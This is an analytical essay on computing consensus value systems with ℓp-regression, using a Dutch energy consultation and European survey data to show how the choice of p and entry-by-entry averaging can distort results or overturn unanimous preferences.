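- With p = infinity, only the largest distance counts, and the best number is 7.5, halfway between the extremes. The 9 has no effect.

Other values of p give results in between. Each person pulls the consensus towards their own number with a force equal to their distance from it raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, the forces balance at about 7.68, where the squared distance to 5 equals the sum of the squared distances to 9 and 10. With p = 1, the exponent is zero, so everyone pulls equally hard at any distance.

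The table below applies the formula to the four friends choosing between a car and car sharing.

| Option and value | Ratings of friends 1 to 4 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, power | 7, 6, 2, 1 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Car, tradition | 7, 3, 1, 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Car, safety | 7, 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Sharing, power | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sharing, tradition | 1, 5, 7, 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 4 |
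| Sharing, safety | 1, 5, 3, 7 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 4 |

With p = 2, the friends' average weights are 0.35 for power, 0.275 for tradition and 0.375 for safety, and sharing scores 4.3 and the car 3.5. With p = infinity, every cell is 4 because friends 1 and 4 gave opposite extreme ratings everywhere, so the options tie under any weights.

With p = 1, the formula can have more than one best solution. When the number of people is even, any number between the two middle ratings is equally close to the group. Abia Alonso proves that the best solution for weights is unique when p is greater than 1, and notes that with p = 1 there could be several, lying near each other. For the friends' ratings, however, the best solutions are far apart. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 are among the best for p = 1. With one set of equally good ratings, these weights make the car win by 4.2 to 3.0, and with another set they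 make sharing win by 5.8 to 2.2, so how the friends travel depends on which solution the software returns.

### Solving the problem for any p

The distance formula comes from González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*. According to Lera-Leri and colleagues, the earlier work could compute a consensus only for p = 1 and p = infinity. Their own contribution was to show that the problem is a case of ℓp-regression, for which good algorithms exist. In ℓp-regression one looks for the list of numbers x that minimises

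*‖Ax − b‖p*

where A is a known table, b is a known list, and the bars mean that one raises every difference to the power p, ignoring signs, adds them up and takes the p-th root. For the list 5, 9, 10, b is that list, A is a column of three 1s and x is the single unknown. To combine the rankings of 795 people over five values, x has five entries and b has 3,975, one for each person and value. If people differ in influence, one multiplies each person's rows in A and b by w^(1/p).

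For p = 1 and p = infinity, linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, solves the problem. For p = 2, the answer is the mean, weighted by influence. For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares. In its basic form, this method starts from a guess, computes a new weighted mean in which people further from the guess count more (or less, if p is below 2), and repeats. This form can fail to converge. With p = 3 and the numbers 5, 9 and 10, starting from the mean, it alternates forever between 8 and 7.33 instead of reaching the correct answer, 7.68. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore chose a version whose inventors proved that it always converges.

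### Combining the values of 795 residents

Lera-Leri and colleagues first tried the method on 795 value systems from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, where residents had divided points among six options and explained their choices. Every resident had the same influence. The table gives each value's position in the consensus ranking, where 1 is the highest possible. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat values as tied if their positions differ by no more than 0.05.

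| Value | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.65 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.95 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place, and the other three values tie behind them. Ties are likely because each resident's positions are whole numbers, and the median of 795 whole numbers is also a whole number. The mean is finer-grained and puts cost-effectiveness ahead of nature. That order holds up to at least p = 10, although the gaps shrink.

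With p = infinity, each value's combined position is the midpoint between its highest and lowest rankings. Among the 795 residents, at least one ranked each value first and at least one ranked it last, so all five values tie at 3. The remaining residents could have submitted any rankings without changing this result. The same will happen in almost any large consultation with a fixed scale, since it takes only one person at each end.

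The interpretations behave similarly. In each resident's table, a cell contains 1 if the resident considers the value relevant to the option and 0 otherwise. With p = 2, the consensus cell is the share of residents who entered 1. The largest shares are 45.2 per cent for leadership when the municipality takes charge, 39.6 per cent for self-determination when residents do it themselves, and 34.9 per cent for nature when a few places generate energy on a large scale.

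None of the 30 shares reaches half, so the median, and therefore the consensus for p = 1, is 0 in every cell. With p = infinity, every cell is 0.5, because at least one resident entered 1 and at least one entered 0 for every value and option.

The municipality couldn't use either of these consensus value systems to choose between the options. The one for p = 1 ranks cost-effectiveness and nature highest but doesn't connect any value with any option. The one for p = infinity makes every value equally relevant to every option. Only a p between these extremes preserves information about which options serve which values. Even then, two options can score almost the same. If all five values count equally, the shares for p = 2 add up to 0.79 for the municipality taking the lead and 0.78 for residents doing it themselves.

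Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how far the consensus lies from each individual entry. Raising p brings it closer to the worst-placed residents but increases the average distance. For the rankings, going from p = 1 to p = infinity reduces the largest distance from 3 positions to 2 and raises the average distance by 8 per cent. For the interpretations, the same change reduces the largest distance from 1 to 0.5 but raises the average distance much more. They report a sevenfold increase, although their table of shares implies a rise from about 0.09 to 0.5, which is a little over fivefold.

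### Combining the values of 34 countries

In the second case, the stakeholders are 34 countries and the two values are religiosity and permissiveness. The data come from the European Values Study, a large survey of what Europeans believe and consider important. Each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is set to the share of its respondents who call religion important in their lives, so 0.5 means indifference between the two. The share is highest in Georgia, at 0.94, and lowest in Czechia, at 0.22.

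The two options are divorce and same-sex parenthood. Each country has a rating for each action under each value, from −1 (the action demotes the value) to 1 (the action promotes it). Lera-Leri and colleagues take the ratings under religiosity from the answers of religious respondents and the ratings under permissiveness from everyone else's. This is crude, since someone who cares little about religion may not value permissiveness either, and they present the case as a simplified illustration rather than a study of European values.

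| Entry in the consensus | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity, countries equal | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Preference for religiosity, weighted by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| Same-sex parenthood under religiosity, weighted | 0.007 | −0.128 | −0.154 | −0.148 |
| Same-sex parenthood under permissiveness, weighted | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.015 | −0.077 |
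| Divorce under religiosity, weighted | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| Divorce under permissiveness, weighted | 0.503 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.159 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks above religiosity for p = 1 and p = 2, largely because Germany, France and Great Britain prefer it. At p = 3 religiosity ranks first, and by p = infinity the preference for it has risen to 0.580.

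Advice based on this consensus could change at an even lower p. The score of same-sex parenthood, calculated as a weighted sum, is 0.11 with p = 1, −0.03 with p = 2 and −0.12 with p = infinity. An adviser that used this score to assess an adoption law would switch from mild approval to mild disapproval between p = 1 and p = 2, while the consensus still put permissiveness first.

The consensus of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia ((0.94 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = 0.58), and the other 32 countries have no influence on it. If Germany's figure rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the consensus would not change, but if Czechia became as religious as Denmark, at 0.24, the consensus would move to 0.59. The other entries for p = infinity also depend on two countries each, so six countries determine the whole "egalitarian" value system of Europe. Azerbaijan and Iceland determine both ratings of same-sex parenthood,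 while the rating of divorce depends on Georgia and Sweden under religiosity and on Armenia and Sweden under permissiveness.

Population makes no difference to these results, which is why the first two rows of the table end in the same number. The regression multiplies each country's rows by w^(1/p), where w is the country's population weight, and this factor approaches 1 for every country as p grows. If one country has 12 per cent of the population and another has 0.05 per cent, the first country's factor is 240 times the second's when p = 1, but only about 1.06 times as large when p = 100. A government that chooses a high p therefore undoes any weighting of countries by population.

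The result for p = 1 with equal countries is fragile for a different reason. When the 34 countries are ranked by religiosity, the middle two are Lithuania, at 0.48, and Russia, at 0.51. Every number between those two has the same total distance from the 34 countries. The reported solution of 0.504 puts religiosity narrowly first, but 0.49 is an equally good solution and would put permissiveness first.

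The choice of stakeholders matters too. With p = 2 and population weights, the consensus of 0.495 is roughly the share of all inhabitants who consider religion important. If the stakeholders were individual inhabitants instead, each with a value of 1 or 0, slightly more than half would have a 0, so the median would fall from 0.444 to 0. The midpoint of the extremes would fall from 0.580 to 0.5. Grouping people into countries before combining their values is a political decision that affects the outcome as much as p does.

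### Are the results utilitarian and egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p an "ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian (it maximises total welfare) and p = infinity as egalitarian (it does the best it can for the worst-off person). The labels go back to González-Pachón and Romero, who derived three principles from one distance formula and named them after Jeremy Bentham, Karl Marx and John Rawls. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the Marxian principle because it often has no solution.

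The distance between a person's value system and the consensus measures disagreement, but these labels treat it as a loss of welfare. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân may agree completely with the consensus ranking and still end up living next to the new wind turbines, while another may disagree with all of it and enjoy cheaper electricity. A utilitarian in Bentham's sense would count the noise and the savings, but the formula includes neither.

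Even if disagreement did reduce welfare, p = 1 would maximise the total only if the loss grew in proportion to the distance. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues make a different assumption. In their model, a stakeholder's utility for one cell of the table is

*utility = −((consensus rating − own rating) ÷ (1 − weight of the value))²*

so large distances hurt disproportionately, and more so under values that the stakeholder considers important. Friends 2 and 3 both rate the car 3 for safety, but friend 2 gives safety a weight of 0.6 and friend 3 only 0.3. If the consensus moves from 3 to 4, friend 2 loses 6.25 units of utility and friend 3 about 2.04. With this definition, the rating that maximises the four friends' total utility is a weighted mean, about 3.06. The median is 3 and the ordinary mean is 3.5. Which p deserves the name "utilitarian" thus depends on an assumption about how disagreement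 affects people, and on a further assumption that one person's units are comparable with another's. Neither case study provides evidence for these assumptions.

In practice, p = 1 works more like a majority vote than like Bentham's calculation. Bentham's sum allows a severe harm to a few people to outweigh a slight benefit to many. The median never allows this, because a rating's distance from the median doesn't affect how much it counts. If people with more than half of a group's total influence give a cell the same rating, that rating becomes the group's.

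The egalitarian label is even less apt. Rawls was concerned with the people who have the least income, opportunity and other basic goods, whereas p = infinity favours the people with the most unusual opinions. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend p = infinity for cases such as converting stairs to ramps, which matters greatly to a minority and hardly at all to most voters. They recommend p = 1 when a small group wants only to sabotage the process. But the formula cannot distinguish these minorities. People who use wheelchairs may have ordinary value systems, in which case p = infinity does nothing for them, while saboteurs who hold the most extreme position get as much power over the result as anyone can have.

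The labels are accurate as shorthand for how the formula treats disagreement, because p = 1 minimises the total and p = infinity minimises the maximum. They become misleading when an official who believes in equality chooses p = infinity because of its name.

### Distance in each cell or for each person

Lera-Leri and colleagues apply p to every cell, so the "worst-off" stakeholder is whoever has the largest disagreement about a single entry. Abia and colleagues apply it to people instead:

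*U = (sum of d^p over every stakeholder)^(1/p)*

Here d is the total distance between one stakeholder's value system and the consensus. The two formulas can select different results. Suppose one possible consensus differs from Anna's ranking by one position on each of five values and matches everyone else's. Another differs from Ben's by two positions on one value and matches everyone else's. With p = infinity, the cell-by-cell formula selects the first, because its largest disagreement is 1 rather than 2. If d is the sum of a person's disagreements, the other formula selects the second, because Ben's total is 2 and Anna's is 5.

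The formula that counts people is the better choice for protecting the most poorly represented person. Someone who disagrees moderately with everything in the consensus may be much worse represented than someone with one strong objection, and a cell-by-cell calculation can't detect this. The cell-by-cell calculation does have a practical advantage, because the computer can solve each cell separately.

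Whether the two formulas agree depends on the definition of d, which Abia and colleagues leave open. If d is the sum of a person's disagreements, the formulas agree for p = 1 when everyone has equal influence. If d is the p-th root of the sum of those disagreements, each raised to the power p, the formulas agree for every finite p. Counting people also doesn't remove the influence of the extremes. In the European case, each country's priorities are a single number, so p = infinity would still produce the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia.

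### Choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to compute the consensus for many values of p and plot how it changes. They identify a transition point, where the consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 and p = infinity, and a limit point, beyond which raising p has almost no effect.

| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, priorities | about 3 | 13 |
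| Energy, interpretations | about 3 | 15 |
| Europe, priorities | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Europe, interpretations | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The same p can therefore have different effects on different data. With p = 8, the European consensus is practically the midpoint of the extremes, whereas cost-effectiveness still ranks first in the energy consensus. A single p might fall below the transition point for priorities but above the one for interpretations, and Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest checking for such mixed cases. The decision-maker should look at the distances between the consensus and the individuals, and judge whether a smaller maximum distance is worth a larger average.

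This procedure helps show what each p does, but the landmarks don't show where the advice changes. In the European case with population weights, religiosity overtakes permissiveness when religiosity's figure passes 0.5. The transition point comes slightly later, at around 0.512, halfway between 0.444 and 0.580. Some settings of p therefore fall in the "utilitarian" zone even though they rank the values in the same order as p = infinity. A decision-maker would learn more from a list of the settings of p at which the recommendation changes.

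Abia and colleagues base their guidance for choosing p on how much the stakeholders' value systems differ. If the systems are similar, p = 1 represents them well and a higher p gives much the same result. If they differ widely, p = 1 leaves some people unrepresented, and a higher p brings the consensus closer to them. For intermediate values of p, they discuss participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Wealthier residents tend to take part more often, and Abia and colleagues suggest that some p between the extremes could compensate for this without overcompensating, though they admit that it is hard to find. Adjusting the social influence w would be a more direct remedy, because an official can increase it specifically for underrepresented residents, while raising p helps anyone with unusual views, rich or poor.

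The choice of p also affects how much people gain by exaggerating, since an extreme answer moves the mean but usually not the median.

Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024) try to avoid choosing a single p. In *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, they compute one consensus that takes several values of p into account, though someone still has to decide which values to include.

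Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, let the stakeholders determine p. Their method takes how strongly each stakeholder prefers egalitarian to utilitarian decisions, converts these preferences into one value of p, and uses it to combine the value systems. They tested it on the 2016 European Social Survey, with 23 countries as stakeholders, two values (traditionalism and hedonism) and one proposal, a social benefit scheme for the whole European Union. The method produced p = 2.5. Each country then "voted" for whichever consensus was closest to its own value system.

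| Consensus | First-choice votes | Points when countries ranked all five |
|---|---|---|
| p from the stakeholders (2.5) | 10 | 76 |
| Transition point (2.2) | 7 | 70 |
| p = 1 | 4 | 27 |
| Several p at once (Salas-Molina and colleagues) | 1 | 39 |
| p = 10, standing in for infinity | 1 | 18 |

Extreme values of p did poorly and middle values did well, but this is weak evidence for asking stakeholders about p, because the transition point did almost as well without using their preferences between principles. When Trevorrow and Ajmeri replaced the real preferences between principles with eight artificial sets, the transition point won in seven of them. The choice of p also hardly affected the advice, since all five consensuses scored the benefit scheme between −0.02 and 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

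The survey contained no question about p, so Trevorrow and Ajmeri used one that asked whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. But a person can want smaller differences in income without wanting unusual opinions to count for more. Even with a better question, the stakeholders' answers would differ, and combining them would itself require a value of p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri therefore combine the answers using many values of p, starting at 1 and rising in steps of 0.1 until the result barely changes, and average the results. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove all bias, because the stopping point affects the average.

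## When does a combined value system recommend what nobody wants?

People can name the same value but mean different things by it. Abia and colleagues give the example of two people who both consider security the most important value. One wants widespread gun ownership so that people can defend themselves, and the other wants strict gun control to reduce gun violence. A consensus value system will still rank security first, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's.

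Suppose two stakeholders each give security a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2. On a scale from −1 to 1, one rates a proposal to let residents carry guns at 1 for security and the other rates it at −1. Both rate it 0.1 for cost because licences bring in a little money. Their own scores for the proposal are 0.82 and −0.78. Their security ratings average 0, so the combined system scores the proposal 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and narrowly approves it because of the licence fees, even though security has the larger weight.

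A score near zero is a fair summary of the views of two people who disagree completely, and 0.02 is also the average of their own scores, so only the explanation is wrong. When people's weights differ as well as their interpretations, the recommendation can be wrong too.

### How averaging reverses a unanimous preference

A hypothetical village must choose between a wind farm owned by residents (option A) and a solar park run by an outside company (option B). Two stakeholders score how well each option serves self-determination and nature, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stakeholder 1 cares mostly about self-determination and thinks the wind farm fully achieves it, but also thinks the turbines ruin the landscape. Stakeholder 2 cares mostly about nature and thinks the wind farm fully serves it by replacing coal, but expects a few residents to run the farm as they please.

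| | Weights (self-determination, nature) | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 1 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Average of each entry | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Stakeholder 1 scores A at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 and B at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Stakeholder 2 gets the same totals with the two values swapped. Both prefer A, but the combined value system recommends B.

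The wind farm does well with each stakeholder because it scores highly under the value that stakeholder cares about. Averaging the weights and the ratings separately discards the information about whose rating belongs with whose weight. Statisticians measure this link by covariance, the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For A and self-determination, the average product is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 2 = 0.45, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the covariance is 0.20. Nature adds another 0.20. The combined system therefore scores A 0.40 lower than the average of the stakeholders' own scores. For B, the covariances add up to −0.32, so the combined system scores it 0.32 higher than that average.

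Changing p doesn't solve the problem. With two stakeholders, every p above 1 puts each entry at the midpoint, so B wins. With p = 1, the formula has many best solutions here, some favouring A and others B.

Replacing the distance formula with another even-handed rule would not help either. Swapping the two stakeholders and also the two values leaves the table unchanged. A rule that combines each entry separately, and treats both people alike and both values alike, must therefore give the two values the same weight and give each option the same combined rating under both. The rule combines a 1 with a 0 for A and a 1 with a 0.2 for B, so B will score at least as high as A unless lowering a rating can raise the combined one.

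Reversals do not always happen. In the example of the four friends choosing how to travel, their own scores average about 3.4 for the car and 4.4 for sharing, close to the combined system's 3.5 and 4.3. The results are close because the friends' disagreements about the ratings have little connection with their weights.

### The same conflict between beliefs and tastes

Economists found this conflict earlier, in group decisions under uncertainty. In the standard theory, an option's score is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A value system's score has the same form, with weights in place of probabilities and ratings in place of utilities. The arithmetic in the table above would be the same if 0.9 and 0.1 were the probabilities that the stakeholders give to two possible futures.

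Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered a group that maximises expected utility and meets three further conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when another would suit its members better (Pareto optimality).

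They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member, whatever the others believe.

The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues satisfies the first condition because it combines weights and ratings separately. The reversal shows that the conflict between combining them separately and respecting unanimous preferences also arises for value systems. Making one stakeholder a dictator over only the weights or only the ratings would not resolve it. With stakeholder 1's weights and the averaged ratings, B still wins by 0.6 to 0.5, and the same happens with stakeholder 1's ratings and the averaged weights. A wins only if stakeholder 1 supplies both, which excludes everyone else's values.

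The parallel is weaker in what the numbers mean. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the French economist and philosopher, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. If each expects to win, at least one is mistaken, and better information might end their agreement. Two people who weigh self-determination and nature differently need not be mistaken about anything. Interpretations fall in between, because whether guns reduce violence is partly a question of fact, while whether self-defence counts as security is not.

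Later work makes group decisions possible by requiring less unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restated the condition on unanimous preferences so that a group can again average beliefs and utilities separately. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, combines utilities by weighted sums and beliefs by geometric means, which also lets the group update its beliefs consistently. Neither approach guarantees that the group will respect every unanimous preference. Under Dietrich's rule, the geometric mean of the village's weights, 0.9 and 0.1, would be 0.3 for both values. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights would again be 0.5 each, and B would still win.

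### Judges who agree on the verdict but not on the grounds

A group can overrule its members even when their views aren't expressed as numbers. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant has to pay damages. The law requires damages only if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent and caused the harm by that negligence.

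| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the majority's findings require yes |

Every judge would dismiss the claim. If the court instead votes on each condition and applies the law to the results, it awards damages.

This is an extreme form of the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions produce contradictory answers. In the usual form, only a majority rejects the conclusion, not everyone. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, treats all members alike, and settles every proposition in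 the same way, using only the members' judgements on that proposition.

The theorem depends on allowing every combination of opinions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the dilemma doesn't arise if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgements are consistent. The three judges can't form such a line, because each condition would require a different judge to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

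List and Pettit's theorem does not apply directly to averaged value systems, which don't contradict themselves because their weights and ratings always produce a proper ranking of the options. But everyone may reject that ranking. Nehring's results are closer to this case because they concern when a group that settles each question separately will overturn a unanimous verdict. The judges could avoid this by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each condition. But Nehring proves that when a decision depends on meeting at least two of four criteria, every rule for settling the criteria separately will overturn a unanimous verdict in some case, unless the rule makes one member a dictator.

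The judges also agree on more than the villagers do. They share a legal rule for deriving the verdict from the three findings, whereas each villager has their own weights.

### Does agreement count if the reasons conflict?

So far the reversal has looked like a plain error, because both stakeholders wanted A. That judgement relies on the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that the principle is too broad. He calls unanimity spurious when people have the same preference for different reasons.

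Mongin's main example is a proposal to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in a flood of foreign goods and people, and supports it in the hope that the old way of life will disappear. The other group expects only a little extra traffic, and supports the bridge because it will make life easier for the poor without endangering the old way of life. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that an international organisation should not use this agreement as a reason to pay for it.

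The argument rests on three claims about an outside observer who has to judge for the whole society:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not in itself such a reason.
3. The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from people's own reasons. When these conflict, the observer needs another principle to decide between them, and the Pareto principle doesn't provide one.

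The disagreement in the bridge example is about facts, but Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everybody knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first consequence and regret the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Each group supports the bridge because the consequence it likes matters more to it than the one it dislikes. The stakeholders in the village resemble these groups, since each supports the wind farm because of a value on which the other stakeholder rates the farm 0.

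Mongin's argument does not show that the village should build the solar park, since he says explicitly that spurious unanimity does not commit the observer to the opposite preference. Averaging every entry amounts to an arbitration principle of the kind he says is missing, and someone would have to justify it. That would be difficult here, because neither stakeholder accepts the averaged ratings, such as the solar park's 0.6, or reasons from them.

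The second claim is the easiest to dispute. If two people are spending their own money and want the same thing, an adviser who tells them to do something else because their reasons clash seems to be interfering. Nehring tries to identify when this objection holds. Suppose two partners are considering an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore sees a 9 per cent chance of success, which is too low to justify investing. But if the adviser averages their probabilities for each event, the chance of success becomes 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, which clearly favours investing.

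If the partners share the profits, Nehring thinks they should not invest, because people are entitled to act on their own views in their own affairs, even if they make mistakes. If they are trustees investing for a child, they have no personal stake and their opinions serve only as evidence. They may reasonably combine their estimates of each event and invest, although neither would have done so alone.

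This distinction gives a decision-support system a usable rule for some cases. Friends choosing how to travel should get what they all want. A hospital committee acting for a patient is closer to the trustees, so if its members vote unanimously but for conflicting reasons, those reasons should be examined. Public decisions often mix the two, since the residents who judge an energy plan also live with its effects. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open. Even for trustees, the argument supports combining estimates of facts much more than it supports averaging two meanings of "nature".

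### Giving a value one meaning or several

Abia and colleagues distinguish personal judgements, where each stakeholder interprets the values individually, from universal judgements, where everyone uses the same interpretations. They recommend personal judgements only if people's interpretations differ slightly. This is sound advice because averaging entry by entry can misstate the group's average score for an option by at most the largest gap between anyone's rating and the average rating. Small differences in interpretation can therefore change which option ranks higher only when the scores are close.

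When stakeholders share the same interpretations, averaging their weights always preserves a unanimous preference. One option's lead over another is then a weighted sum of the same rating differences for every stakeholder, so the lead under the averaged weights is the average of the individual leads. If all the individual leads are positive, their average is too.

Medians offer no such guarantee. Suppose three people each give a common value a weight of 0.6, a favourite value of their own 0.38, and each of the other two people's favourites 0.01. They agree that option X rates 0.4 under the common value and 1 under the other three, while option Y rates 1 under the common value and 0 under the other three. Everyone prefers X, by 0.64 to 0.60. The median weights are 0.6, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which favour Y by 0.60 to 0.27. As with the three judges, everyone has a decisive reason, but only a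 minority holds each reason, so it is lost when the views are combined. Abia Alonso requires the consensus weights to add up to 1 while searching for the smallest distance, which in this case returns the missing weight to the three favourite values and restores X.

A system can also impose shared interpretations, but this hides the problem instead of solving it. If the village adopts stakeholder 1's ratings for everyone, stakeholder 2's weights give A a score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.92. With the average weights, B again wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The system no longer appears to overrule a unanimous preference, because it now records stakeholder 2 as a supporter of the solar park, even though stakeholder 2 has not changed their mind.

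Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, accept that people with opposed views would first have to agree on a common definition. They suggest that discussion might help, since people who still disagree about what to do may come to agree on what the dispute is about. A shared definition of security needs little argument in road planning, where the word nearly always refers to the risk of accidents, but in a debate about guns, choosing the definition would largely settle the dispute.

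Another possibility is to split the value. The same researchers propose replacing "security" with "personal security", which supporters of gun ownership would weight more heavily, and "public security", which supporters of gun control would weight more heavily. In the village, we can split self-determination and nature into each stakeholder's version. Each stakeholder gives all their weight to their own versions, so the average weights are 0.45 for stakeholder 1's self-determination, 0.05 for stakeholder 1's nature, 0.05 for stakeholder 2's self-determination and 0.45 for stakeholder 2's nature. A now scores 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.90, and B scores 0.28.

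Splitting removes the reversal completely because it keeps each rating with the right weight. But if everyone gets a private version of every value, averaging the weights amounts to averaging people's final scores, and the consensus value system is just a list of what each person thinks. For the Dutch energy consultation, which had 795 residents and five values, the list would have 3,975 entries. Splitting is more useful when people fall into a few groups that each give a value a recognisable meaning, as they may with guns. The system must then ask everyone again, since a person who said "security" may care about both kinds. If it combines the answers with p = 1, any meaning that most people give no weight will disappear from the result.

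Abia and colleagues also suggest leaving out values that people interpret too differently, as measured by variance, for example. In the gun example, this would remove the value that both people consider most important. Licence fees would still determine the recommendation, but their influence would now be visible. In the village, any strict threshold would remove both values. The test is therefore more useful for detecting when a single consensus makes no sense than for producing one. A system that used it should report which values it left out and how much weight people had given them, because a recommendation based on the remaining fifth of someone's priorities hardly represents that person.

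### Matching decisions instead of values

All these remedies try to repair the values before the system draws a conclusion. Minimal decision divergence starts from the conclusion. Under this principle, a consensus value system should lead to decisions as similar as possible to those that the individual value systems lead to. Abia Alonso's thesis contains an early version, which measures the difference between scores:

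*Divergence = (sum of |own score − consensus score|^p over every stakeholder and every option)^(1/p)*

In the village, both stakeholders score A at 0.90 and B at 0.28, but the averaged system scores A at 0.50 and B at 0.60. With p = 1, the divergence is 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72 for each stakeholder and 1.44 in total. A consensus that matches the stakeholders' scores has a divergence of 0, so the principle selects A.

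To reach that result, the system has to change the ratings as well as the weights. If it keeps the averaged ratings, every set of weights gives 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The thesis adjusts only the weights because it assumes that everyone shares the same interpretations. Abia Alonso proves that, under this assumption, the method gives the same weights as simply combining people's weights if p = 2, or if there are only two values or only two people.

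Where the methods do differ, matching decisions can discard a person's reasons, as an example in the thesis shows. Three residents judge commuting by private car. One cares only about individual freedom, under which it scores 1. Another cares only about the environment and the third only about efficient transport, and it scores −1 under both. Combining the weights directly gives each value a weight of one third, whatever p is. Matching decisions with p = 1 aims for the median score of −1, which requires giving freedom no weight. Freedom therefore drops out of the group's values because its supporter is outvoted on commuting by car, even though that resident cares about nothing else.

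The remaining weights are arbitrary. The thesis reports 0.5 each for the environment and efficient transport, but 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the same score. Abia Alonso states that the solution is unique for p above 1, but this holds only if there are enough different options to tell the values apart, and here there is only one option for three values.

Abia Alonso also tried both methods on 36 countries in the European Values Study, with four values. The table shows the results for p = infinity. The last two rows apply each set of weights to the average ratings in the thesis.

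| | Combining weights | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.285 | 0.257 |
| Permissiveness | 0.215 | 0.090 |
| Liberalism | 0.237 | 0.341 |
| Conservatism | 0.263 | 0.312 |
| Score of divorce | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Score of same-sex parenthood | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The scores hardly differ, but the weight of permissiveness falls by more than half, and liberalism replaces religiosity as the most important value. If a government used the second column to explain "what Europeans value", it would be reporting little more than a by-product of the calculation.

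Nehring describes a similar trade-off in court. One rule that never overturns a unanimous verdict chooses the combination of findings and verdict whose least supported part has the most support. In an example with seven judges, five oppose damages throughout. When two of those five change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, the rule reverses the court's finding on negligence, although no judge has changed their mind about that. Nehring calls the new finding a post-hoc rationalisation of the verdict.

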